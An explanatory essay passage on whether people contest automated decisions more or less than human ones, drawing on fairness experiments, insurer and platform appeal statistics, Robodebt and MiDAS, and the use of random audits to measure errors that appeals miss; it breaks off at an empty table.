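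### How much human involvement people want

If the complaint is that no person looked at the case, adding a person should help. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested this at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate procedures for deciding where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four arrangements and didn't learn how any case turned out. The average fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

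- 5.20 when an official always made his or her own analysis as well as consulting the algorithm;
- 4.89 when an official decided without an algorithm;
- 4.84 when an official usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes checked;
- 4.64 when the algorithm decided alone.

Participants liked the machine least when it acted alone, but they rated it about as accurate as the unaided official (4.83 versus 4.90, a difference that could be due to chance). Controlling for perceived accuracy barely reduced their dislike of the machine. This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that people worry mostly about error. The results may differ because RAND's respondents had just read about someone who suffered from a bad decision, which gave them a reason to think about mistakes, while these participants were judging a procedure in the abstract.

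The description of the machine acting alone also said that no human decision-maker could override the result. Participants may have rated the procedure lower for being final as much as for being automatic, and they might have rated an algorithm higher if people could appeal its decisions. Even so, a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale is a small difference, and all four ratings were above the midpoint. Such mild dislike seems unlikely to lead many people to appeal until something goes wrong for them.

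The similar ratings for the second and third arrangements are more troubling for anyone who hopes distrust will expose errors. People rated an official who mostly follows the algorithm about as fair as one who does all the work. If people want a human involved, as most of Claudy and colleagues' job applicants did, an organisation might satisfy them by adding somebody who rarely checks anything. That would remove a reason to complain while leaving most of the machine's errors in place.

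### After the first visible mistake

The strongest evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard comes from an experiment in which the machine's decisions were no worse. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) describes the experiment, run at the University of Toronto with 179 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with a prediction of whether each applicant would repay. Some participants were told the predictions came from "a credit analyst" and others that they came from "a statistical model". After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

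Eight of the ten applicants had repaid, and the predictions wrongly marked four of those eight as bad risks. Half of the participants saw these errors divided equally between men and women. The others saw all four errors made about women, so every woman who had repaid was marked as a bad risk.

Across the experiment, participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst by about a third of a standard deviation. They also rated it as less accurate and harder to understand, although both deciders had given them the same information. The largest gap, about half a standard deviation, was in ratings of whether their own bank should use the model or the analyst. In written comments, 11 people praised the analyst and 2 praised the model. Two people who had seen the analyst's errors affect only women described the analyst as fair.

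Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally before they saw the first error. Afterwards, when the errors affected only women, ratings of the model dropped further than ratings of the analyst. When the errors affected both sexes, the difference between the drops could have been due to chance, but with about 45 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

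Most people affected by a decision never see such mistakes, which is a problem for this view. A refused borrower is in much the same position as Mok and colleagues' participants before the first error, when it made no difference whether a model or an analyst had made the assessment. Those participants were also observers with nothing at stake, and nobody asked them whether they would contest anything.

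But some people can recognise an error without help. A claimant knows whether she committed fraud, and a job applicant may be convinced, rightly or wrongly, that he was the best candidate. Distrust of machines should therefore produce more appeals when a decision rests on facts the person already knows than when it rests on a prediction. RAND's results fit this pattern, since the complaint rate differed reliably between the AI and the human decider only in the benefits story, where the mistake was plain. However, the two stories also differ in other ways, including how easy it is to imagine appealing.

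Mistakes that affect other people may matter too. After respondents had read two stories, Treyger and colleagues asked them whether humans or AI generally make more accurate decisions. Humans were chosen by 55.7% of those who had read only about human deciders and 77.6% of those who had read about two AI decisions. If two short stories can shift opinion that far, a scandal like the one in Michigan might lead people to question decisions they would otherwise have accepted. However, the survey measured these opinions within minutes of the stories, and the effect may not last.

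### Objecting to a boss who can't take offence

Apart from distrust, people might contest a machine's decision more readily because a program can't take offense. Telling a manager that she got your appraisal wrong is awkward and can be risky, since she may resent it and will still be your manager next year.

*Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, an undated preprint by Wang, Sun and colleagues, describes three experiments with Chinese participants. In the first, 186 people imagined being a factory worker, a driver or a salesperson whose boss was either a man or an algorithm. The boss controlled their workload, appraisals and pay. In the scenario, they had noticed a flaw in something the boss had designed, and the boss then asked whether employees were dissatisfied with anything. On a nine-point scale, participants' willingness to speak up averaged 7.13 with the algorithm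 and 6.70 with the man.

In the second experiment, with 198 people, the difference appeared when the problem was how to divide up work, but not when colleagues were quarrelling. The third, with 453 people, examined the reasons. Participants expected the algorithm to treat them more fairly and felt safer telling it what they thought. Those who felt safer were more willing to speak up. Once the researchers controlled for this feeling of safety, perceived fairness was not linked to willingness to speak up.

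The belief that a machine has no grudges may therefore encourage objections as well as acceptance, because people don't expect it to resent a complaint. Both effects can occur in one person. Suppose an employee would gain £1,000 if her employer corrected her bonus. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is wrong and a 40% chance that a review would correct an error, so contesting it is worth £120 to her. The form would take £40 worth of her time, and she would pay £150 to avoid annoying the manager who set the bonus, so she doesn't contest it. If a program had set the bonus, she might halve her estimate of the chance of error to 15%, which would reduce the value of contesting it to £60. But she would appeal, because she would have nobody to annoy and her only cost would be the £40 worth of time.

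It is uncertain whether this happens outside an example. Wang and colleagues measured willingness to make suggestions that the boss had asked for, which is very different from an uninvited appeal over one's own pay. In the second and third experiments, they also adjusted their results for how well participants thought the boss could handle suggestions. That removes much of R from the comparison, and a machine might do badly on R. The unadjusted averages were still higher for the algorithm, but in the third experiment only by 7.26 to 6.96.

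A lower social risk could matter only to people who must keep dealing with whoever made the decision, such as employees or pupils. A stranger whom a bank has turned down has little to lose by annoying its staff. A person also usually ends up handling an appeal against a program's decision. If that person is the manager who chose the software, or who must explain to her own boss why its ratings keep changing, the employee still risks annoying her.

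## The view that cost and information decide who appeals

That employee would face much the same risk if the manager had set the bonus herself. People who hold a third view think most cases are like this. They think whether someone contests a decision depends mainly on whether she hears about it, knows she can object, can manage the effort and feels safe objecting. Her beliefs about who or what made the decision matter much less.

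In the inequality E × R × V > C, the first two views disagree about whether a machine lowers or raises E, the perceived chance of error. On the third view, C is usually so high that neither change affects whether people appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay £400 for a patient's treatment, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that a review would correct an error. If an appeal requires phone calls, a form and a letter from her doctor, and she values the time and trouble at £150, she would have to be about 94% sure that the insurer was wrong for the appeal to be worthwhile. Learning that a computer had refused the claim would rarely make her that sure.

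Unlike the experiments in the last two sections, the evidence for this view includes records of real appeals. But those records rarely cover what people believed.

### Eighty-five million refusals

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, analyses reports from insurers that sell plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. In 2024 these insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 3 in every 1,000. The insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed.

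Many patients don't know they can appeal beyond their insurer. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of people believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% knew they had this right. When insurers upheld a refusal, patients took only about 4% of cases to an outside reviewer.

Some of the claims that patients didn't contest may still have been paid. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and a clinic can sometimes get paid by filing a new claim. Trust in insurers doesn't explain the low contest rate well, because 66% of insured adults told KFF in January 2026 that delays and denials were a major problem. The perceived impartiality of machines is also unlikely to explain much of it. Insurers already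 use automated systems to process claims, but KFF notes that the public knows little about them, and patients who don't know that software assessed their claims can't be accepting denials because they think the software is impartial.

The contest rate is much higher in Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public health insurance. These plans often require prior authorization, in which the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed. V is higher here because a patient waiting for treatment has more to gain than one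 disputing a bill, and C is lower because her doctor can do some of the work.

The contest rate also varies between insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. A difference in their customers' opinions of computers is unlikely to explain a gap that large. However, Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its refusals may be of a different kind.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, for 2025. On appeal, large insurers overturned 67% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplace. These figures cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests, so the 67% isn't necessarily a fall from 80.7%. The programmes may differ because a refusal upheld by a Medicare Advantage insurer goes automatically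 to an independent reviewer, while in the other two programmes the patient has to pursue the case. Government inspectors have suggested that the automatic review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully.

### What an overturn rate leaves out

It is tempting to read the 80.7% as meaning that Medicare Advantage insurers get four out of five refusals wrong. But the figure describes only the refusals that somebody appealed. If a is the contest rate, o the overturn rate and u the share of uncontested refusals that a review would have overturned, then:

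share of all refusals that a review would overturn = a × o + (1 − a) × u

In 2024, 11.5% of refusals were appealed and 80.7% of those were overturned, which is about 9.3% of all refusals. Nobody knows what share of the unappealed refusals would have been overturned on review. If it was 5%, a review of every refusal would have overturned about 14% of them, and if it was 50%, about 54%. The appeal figures alone are compatible with any total from 9.3% to 97.8%. For marketplace claims, which patients rarely appeal, the range is from about 0.1% to 99.8%.

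The people who appeal could have much better cases than those who don't, which would make u low. But u could be high if most people with good cases don't know that they can appeal or are too ill to try. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, shows how far apart the two rates can be. The contest and overturn rates below are KFF's figures for prior authorization in 2022, and the last column is their product.

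| Service | Contest rate | Overturn rate | Refusals overturned on appeal, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Patients and suppliers contested equipment refusals least often but won most often when they did. Perhaps only people with excellent cases contested them, which would mean that few of the uncontested refusals were wrong. Or the refusals may often have been wrong and most people let them stand, which would mean that many of the uncontested ones were errors. The figures fit both explanations.

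An overturned refusal wasn't necessarily a mistake either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. To estimate u, somebody would have to review a random sample of the uncontested refusals.

### Appeals that take a few taps

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a free way to challenge decisions to remove their posts or restrict their accounts. Over about two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome, according to Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*,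 which bases this calculation on the platforms' official reports.

The contest rate is harder to establish, because platforms have published conflicting counts of their own decisions. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the platforms' reports for the same six months with the records they sent to an EU database. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules, but its database records showed 169.2 million. It handled 15.4 million complaints, so its contest rate was about 6% or 9%, depending on which count is used. For Snapchat, the same calculation, including actions prompted by users' reports, gives 0.7% or 5%. These rates are rough because some complaints concern earlier decisions.

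Even 6% is about twenty times the rate for marketplace health claims. This fits the view that people contest more when it takes less effort, because complaining in an app is much easier than appealing to an insurer. Patients contest less even though a medical bill usually matters more than a deleted video, which ought to have the opposite effect. But the two kinds of decision differ too much for the comparison to prove anything, and many of the claims that insurers refuse are small or duplicated.

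Users who want an outside opinion can go to an independent dispute body, but they submitted only 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, said in a press release that most people don't know such bodies exist (TechBuzz Ireland, *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*). The centre benefits from publicity, but its caseload supports the claim. Facebook and Instagram accounted for most of its cases, and Courthouse News reports that this was partly because their owner, Meta, makes the route easier to find.

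The dispute bodies' results also show that an overturn rate can be misleading. Maynard found that 85.5% of their decisions in that half-year went against the platform. But at Appeals Centre Europe, in the period Courthouse News describes, nearly two-thirds of users' wins came because the platform failed to hand over the disputed post. When the centre did see the post, users won about half the time.

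Users who win a dispute don't always get their post back. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that at another body, User Rights, complainants finally got what they wanted 69% of the time for TikTok and less than 7% of the time for Meta's platforms. If users knew these odds, R would be very low for Meta, and the cost view would predict few disputes. Yet Meta's users, who could find the form but probably didn't know the odds, supplied most of the cases at Appeals Centre Europe.

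### Machines and people on the same appeal route

Comparing automated and human decisions that people can contest in the same way helps separate the effect of the decider from that of cost. YouTube comes close to allowing this comparison. Its Content ID system checks uploaded videos against copyrighted works and makes a claim when it finds a match, but rights holders can also make claims by hand. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the manual claims and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

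Uploaders may dispute manual claims more often than automated ones because manual claims are wrong more often, whatever uploaders think of the claimant. Manual claims fill a gap left by the automated system, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains, so they probably include more of the difficult cases. Google credits the lower dispute rate for automated claims to years of tuning its software. TorrentFreak comments that human intervention seems to trigger more complaints, which would instead support the view that people accept a machine's decision more readily.

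The low dispute rate for both kinds of claim isn't good evidence that the claims are accurate, either. The digital rights group EFF says that creators feel pressure from YouTube not to dispute claims and fear losing their channels if they do. When uploaders did dispute a claim, they won more than 65% of the time, typically because the claimant withdrew or didn't reply in time.

Traffic tickets could offer another comparison, since a driver can receive one from a camera or a police officer and fight either in court, but the two sources here don't show which kind drivers contest more often. Moneywise reports that drivers in Rochester, New York, contested 239 of the thousands of camera tickets issued on one highway, and 40 of them won. One driver said he felt he had to prove that he wasn't speeding. The report gives no matching figure for officer tickets. Craig Gillespie's *Motorists Can Beat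 Speeding Tickets*, a page on a lawyer's website, reproduces a newspaper's comparison of overturn rates in Scottsdale, Arizona, where judges dismissed 13% of contested camera tickets and 7% of contested officer tickets.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of who or what makes the decision. To isolate it, an organisation would have to send out otherwise identical decisions, randomly vary whether the notice named a person or a program, and count the appeals in each group.

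### Staying silent when the decider is human

If people also fail to contest the decisions of officials they distrust, something other than faith in machines must be holding them back. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, a 2024 study presented at CHI, a leading human–computer interaction conference, describes two places where this happens, neither of which used an algorithm. Near Chennai, India, the researchers interviewed members of the Irula, an Indigenous community, who were applying for free land deeds. Around Boston, in the United States, they interviewed people seeking or trying to keep housing assistance. They also interviewed officials, lawyers and charity workers in both places.

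The Irula applicants had little reason to think the officials impartial. Officials asked for bribes and claimed never to have received applications, and most of the local elected leaders came from dominant castes. In one village, residents said their leader had pushed them down the list for housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. If perceived impartiality alone decided who contests, the applicants should have been eager to do so. But following up an application meant losing a day's pay, travelling a long way and paying for photocopies. Some women were afraid to face officials alone and said "we can't speak well or courageously".

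In Boston, applicants often didn't learn about a problem in time. They generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, and some had no fixed address. One woman checked on her application for about a decade before discovering that the authority had removed her from the waiting list, and the staff told her to reapply.

In both places, the most useful help came from other people. Charity workers near Chennai, who were Irula themselves, kept copies of applications and had officials sign and date them at each visit, so that the officials could not later deny having seen them. They also went to meetings with applicants and sometimes organised sit-ins. In Boston, case managers explained deadlines, and lawyers retold people's stories in terms the authority would recognise. A tenant might only apologise for her behaviour, whereas a lawyer would describe the treatment she was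 receiving and how it would stop the behaviour from happening again.

An explanation can matter little to whether someone appeals. The Boston-area authority refused a woman from El Salvador priority for housing, and she appealed successfully with a case manager's help. Afterwards she still didn't understand why it had refused her. She said she wouldn't appeal again, because "I don't wanna bother anybody" and she was grateful to be in the country.

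The interviews are good evidence that cost and fear can keep people from contesting decisions even when no machine is involved, but they can't show how common this is. The researchers recruited most of the applicants through charities, lawyers and case managers, so they met few people who had given up without help. The interviews also don't rule out an additional effect of machines. The study cites earlier research on people affected by AI decisions about loans, jobs and medical diagnoses, in which their sense of the AI's authority and feelings of obligation were stronger than their scepticism or sense of injustice.

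### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two government computer systems made so many errors that it would have been valuable for many people to contest their decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, checked whether people had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming.

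Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government asked people to explain such discrepancies, and if they didn't reply or couldn't supply the evidence, it could use the average to calculate a debt. To disprove the debt, people could have to find payslips several years old.

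In 2021 a Federal Court judge approving a settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected money from about 381,000 of them, or 88%. This doesn't show how many accepted the debt, because the government took some of the money directly from tax refunds and benefits.

Some people did contest their debts and win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. An appeal might have led to a binding judgment, but the government didn't appeal against his rulings and kept using the method for other people. The scheme collapsed in 2019, after legal aid lawyers took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Amato had found out about the debt when the government took her tax refund.

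Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, searched for fraud in unemployment claims. When its records didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked because her benefits had ended. If she didn't answer in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. Some people learned of this only when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

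After lawsuits, press reports and a state audit, Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. It announced in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of those with some staff involvement. The review covered a whole set of decisions, so it showed an error rate that appeal figures couldn't.

The totals for both schemes count wrongful debts and fraud findings, not objections, so they don't show how often people contested decisions. The schemes do show that inadequate notice and the burden of proof were serious obstacles. A person who never sees the letter can't contest the decision, even if she doubts the machine is impartial. Lawyers reduced these obstacles by bringing group claims, which spread the cost of a challenge over many people, as they did for British sub-postmasters in the Post Office Horizon case.

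Some people may also have stayed silent because they believed the computer. Someone who had forgotten what she earned five years earlier could assume that the government's figure was correct. But she might be trusting the tax office's records or doubting her own memory, and neither requires believing that a machine is impartial. The evidence that burden kept people from appealing is stronger, because the obstacles were built into both systems. Deference to computers would have to be inferred from people's silence, which has several other explanations.

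### AI-drafted appeals as a test

Chatbots offer a way to test this view. They can turn a few notes into a formal letter of appeal within minutes, which lowers the cost of appealing without changing who made the original decision. If cost stops people from appealing, the share of decisions that people contest should rise as more of them use chatbots.

There is little evidence so far. *What happens when AI writes the appeal* (Boymal, 2025) describes an email that a student sent to one of Boymal's colleagues at an Australian university. The email defended the student's work in great detail against every marking criterion, and Boymal suspected that AI had helped. He expects more such appeals but gives no figures.

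Insurance records show no sudden jump in the contest rate through 2024, even though chatbots were already in wide use by then. KFF found that the rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then slipped to 11.5% in 2024. The marketplace rate was still below 1% in 2024. The large insurers' figures for 2025 don't show whether this changed because, according to KFF, insurers had to publish only the percentage of appeals that succeeded, not how many they received.

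If chatbots drafted appeal letters for free and the contest rate stayed flat, that wouldn't refute the cost view, because writing the letter is only part of the cost. Suppose drafting accounts for £50 of the £150 that an appeal costs the patient at the start of this section. With a free chatbot, she would still face £100 of phone calls and medical paperwork, and would still need to be about 63% sure that the insurer was wrong for an appeal to be worthwhile. A chatbot also couldn't help someone who never received the decision, or who was afraid of her landlord.

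A rise in appeals wouldn't prove that beliefs are unimportant either. A chatbot might tell the patient that the refusal looks mistaken, which raises E, or supply the legal phrase that gets a reviewer's attention, which raises R. One of the Boston lawyers said that tenants often have good legal arguments but don't know the terms that prompt an agency to act. A fair test would give a drafting tool to a random half of the people who receive a refusal and ask both halves how likely they think an error is.

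If making appeals easier mostly attracts people with weak cases, the overturn rate should fall. In Medicare Advantage, it stayed above 80% from 2019 to 2024 while the contest rate rose by about half. The additional appeals were apparently about as strong as the earlier ones, which suggests that some uncontested refusals would have been overturned on appeal. However, the mix of refusals may also have changed over those years.

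When appealing is easy, organisations can make it harder again. The Digital Services Act lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. YouTube dealt with about 7 million complaints in the same period and reversed 9.6% of them, one of the lowest rates among the large platforms. Some of the suspended users were no doubt abusing the system, but the figures don't show how many had a good case the next time YouTube removed a video.

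## The view that fewer appeals can be justified

People who hold a fourth view think a fall in appeals can be good, because an appeal without merit wastes the time of the person who brings it and of a reviewer who could be reading a better case. If a program makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, fewer people have grounds to appeal, and people who judge the program correctly will contest its decisions less often.

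The other three views predict what people will do. This one is about whether a low contest rate is a problem, so someone could hold it along with any of the others.

### The case for fewer appeals

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that appeals let a legal system use what losing litigants know about mistakes in their own cases. A higher court doesn't need to recheck every judgment, because people harmed by an error will come forward.

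Each appeal still costs money. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2009) gives an example in which an appeal costs the two sides and the court a combined $100,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. Going straight to a full appeal is worth the money only if the chance of a reversal is above 40%. A $20,000 preliminary review could identify the promising cases among the weaker ones. If the review always shows that the chance is either 10% or 90%, it pays for itself once the initial chance reaches about 23%. Below 23%, the case should end without a review or an appeal.

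Litigants tend to appeal too often by this standard because they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's. According to Shavell, people in the United States bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and about three-quarters fail. But a cheap preliminary review would also attract people who now find an appeal too expensive, which Shavell counts as a benefit.

Legal scholars who defend algorithmic decisions argue that machines make fewer errors than people, which is a premise of the case for fewer appeals. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write that algorithms generally outperform people, though people do better at some tasks, and that avoiding a more accurate algorithm appears to be a serious mistake. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that officials should ask whether the human or the digital process works better, not whether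 the digital one is perfect.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide, including accuracy, and finds that none justifies it in general. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), and quotes Huq as saying that a person wronged by a flawed tool is due a better machine decision rather than a human review.

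Huq argues in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that appeals can add errors. He imagines that most objections to exam grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If some of these parents persuade a fallible human reviewer, more grades are wrong after the appeals than before.

Invented figures can show how this could happen. Suppose a very accurate program refuses 10,000 people and only 100 of the refusals are wrong. People contest 20% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones, and reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong ones they see and 5% of the correct ones. The appeals fix 16 errors but also overturn about 25 correct refusals. At these rates, appeals add more errors than they remove whenever fewer than about 1.5% of refusals are wrong. The appeals might still be worthwhile, since paying one person who doesn't qualify for a benefit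 may do less harm than leaving someone who does qualify with nothing.

Huq also cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human review to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is weaker evidence against appeals than it sounds, because an expert who second-guesses a prediction may have no new information, while a claimant who brings a missing payslip gives the reviewer a fact that the program never had.

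Other lawyers dispute the premise. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, think the argument that machines can replace bad human deciders is far too optimistic for decisions about people. Someone can also be disappointed with human review without wanting people to object less. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed on every count, including accuracy, but calls for other legal mechanisms to foster human agency.

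### Accuracy has to be the reason

Even if the premise is true, a fall in appeals is justified only if it happens because errors fell. The woman in the first section halved her estimate of error when she learned that a computer had refused her loan. If the bank's staff used to wrongly refuse 20% of people like her and the program wrongly refuses 10%, she was right to halve it. If the program is no better than the staff, she has given up an appeal worth making. In both cases, the bank sees only that she didn't appeal.

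People seem to consider accuracy when they are told about it. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people. Each person chose whether a human or an algorithm should decide about a gift card, a loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. When one decider had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate one. When the two were equally accurate, the choices split almost evenly. With no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human.

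These respondents were choosing a decision-maker in advance, so the survey doesn't show how they would have reacted to a refusal. They could also see error rates, which refused borrowers usually can't.

### Two changes that look the same

An overseer who has only the appeal records can't tell a more accurate system from a more trusted one. The table shows this with invented figures for 10,000 adverse decisions. In every column, reviewers overturn 80% of the contested decisions that are wrong and 5% of those that are right.

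| | Original system | People contest half as often | The system makes half as many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions contested | 160 (20%) | 80 (10%) | 80 (20%) |
| Right decisions contested | 460 (5%) | 230 (2.5%) | 230 (2.4%) |
| **Appeals** | **620** | **310** | **310** |
| **Decisions overturned** | **151 (24%)** | **about 76 (24%)** | **about 76 (24%)** |
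| Real errors fixed | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 672 | 736 | 336 |

The overseer sees only the two rows in bold. In the second column, the decisions are as bad as before, but people now think the decider is impartial and contest half as many of both the right and the wrong ones. Appeals and overturned decisions both halve, so the system looks twice as good to the overseer. The overturn rate stays at 24% because the mix of strong and weak cases hasn't changed.

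In the third column, the system really has improved. People with a wrong decision contest it as often as before, while people with a right one contest less often because they have noticed the improvement. The overseer sees the same figures as in the second column, but fewer than half as many people are left with an uncorrected error.

The overturn rate would be a clue if people kept contesting right and wrong decisions at the old rates after errors halved. There would then be 560 appeals, and reviewers would overturn only 16% of them. But this view expects people to respond to the improvement by changing how often they appeal.

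The example also contains a good argument for the view. Appeals fixed only 16% of the errors in the original system, so losing half of them does limited harm. If contest rates halved, cutting errors from 800 to 730 would be enough to keep the number of people with an uncorrected error from rising. A program that makes 9% fewer errors than the staff it replaced could therefore make up for a large and entirely unjustified fall in appeals. The bank's customers would still be worse off than if they had the better program and contested its decisions as often as before.

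### Checking decisions that nobody contested

To find out which column describes a system, an overseer can draw a random sample of uncontested decisions and review them. In the original system, people left 9,380 decisions uncontested, of which 640 were wrong, or 6.8%. A random audit of 400 should find about 27 errors. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and n is the size of the sample. With p = 0.068 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 4.4% to 9.3%. The overseer would learn that somewhere between 400 and 900 errors were still standing, although appeals had fixed only 128.

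The same audit would usually distinguish the other two columns, because it should find about 7.4% of uncontested decisions wrong if people merely contest less and 3.3% if the system has improved. An organisation that wants to credit its new software with a fall in appeals therefore needs audits from both before and after the switch.

The United States already runs audits like this for unemployment benefits. Every week, each state draws a random sample of refused claims for independent state investigators to check. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the sample at 450 refusals per state per year, split equally among three kinds of refusal. The department reports one error rate for all sampled refusals and another that leaves out errors the agency had already corrected or an appeal had already reversed, so comparing the two shows how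 much those corrections and appeals reduce the error rate.

According to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, investigators interview people again and collect new data as well as rereading the file. Over ten years, they found that between 9% and 19% of refusals were improper. In 2023, 11.3% of refusals for insufficient past earnings were improper nationally, compared with 25.6% in California and 34.8% in Georgia. The audits also help to locate the cause of errors. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors that investigators found in these refusals.

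*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) is an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General of the private Medicare plans whose appeal figures appeared in the last section. It used a random sample of refusals, both appealed and unappealed, from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. Coding experts and doctors reviewed 247 refusals to approve treatment and estimated that in 13.3% of such refusals (95% interval 8.9% to 19.3%), the request had met Medicare's rules. Only 2.8% of such refusals were both wrong and reversed within three months, so about four out of five wrong refusals had not been reversed by then.

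That estimate couldn't have come from appeal records. Insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016, but successful appeals in 2018 amounted to only about 6% of refusals to approve treatment. In the audit's sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that somebody appealed, so the other wrong refusals evidently stood because nobody appealed them.

The inspectors also audited refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received. One insurer's software had picked the wrong tax number for a clinic and refused a $108 physiotherapy bill. The insurer noticed only when the inspectors asked for the file, then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other bills. Clinics that lose small sums one at a time may never find it worthwhile to look for such a fault.

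The two programmes show that audits can measure errors that appeals miss. Neither compares software with staff, so they don't show whether machines make fewer errors.

### What an audit can get wrong

An audit's accuracy depends on its reviewers. Suppose the auditors in the invented example are no better than the appeal reviewers, so they recognise 80% of wrong decisions and mistakenly judge 5% of right ones to be wrong. They would report that about 10% of uncontested decisions were wrong when the true figure was 6.8%, and nearly half of the errors they reported would be sound decisions. A larger sample would make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it. If they defer to the machine, as some professionals do, they will miss errors instead.

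The HHS Office of Inspector General tried to avoid wrongly faulting insurers. Whenever a doctor thought that an insurer had refused necessary treatment, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the refusal counted as an error. When the first doctor thought the treatment was unnecessary, the refusal usually counted as correct without a panel, so the audit may have missed some errors. The reviewers also had only the records that insurers sent them.

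Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as an error. One insurer refused a chest scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. The inspectors' doctors considered the scan necessary, and Medicare's rules don't require the X-ray. But the regulator lets insurers add some of their own criteria, and its guidance was too vague for the inspectors to tell whether the regulator would consider this refusal improper.

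Careful reviews are expensive, so samples stay small and miss rare problems. If a fault affects one decision in 2,000, a random audit of 400 decisions has about an 82% chance of including no cases of it. An appeal may be a better way to find such a fault, especially if it does serious harm and the person affected can recognise it. Even the Medicare audit found too few wrong refusals to estimate how common each cause was.

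### When one group complains less than another

Appeals can also mislead an overseer about who suffers from the errors. The next table divides the original system's 10,000 decisions between two invented groups. The totals, including 620 appeals and 151 overturned decisions, are unchanged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
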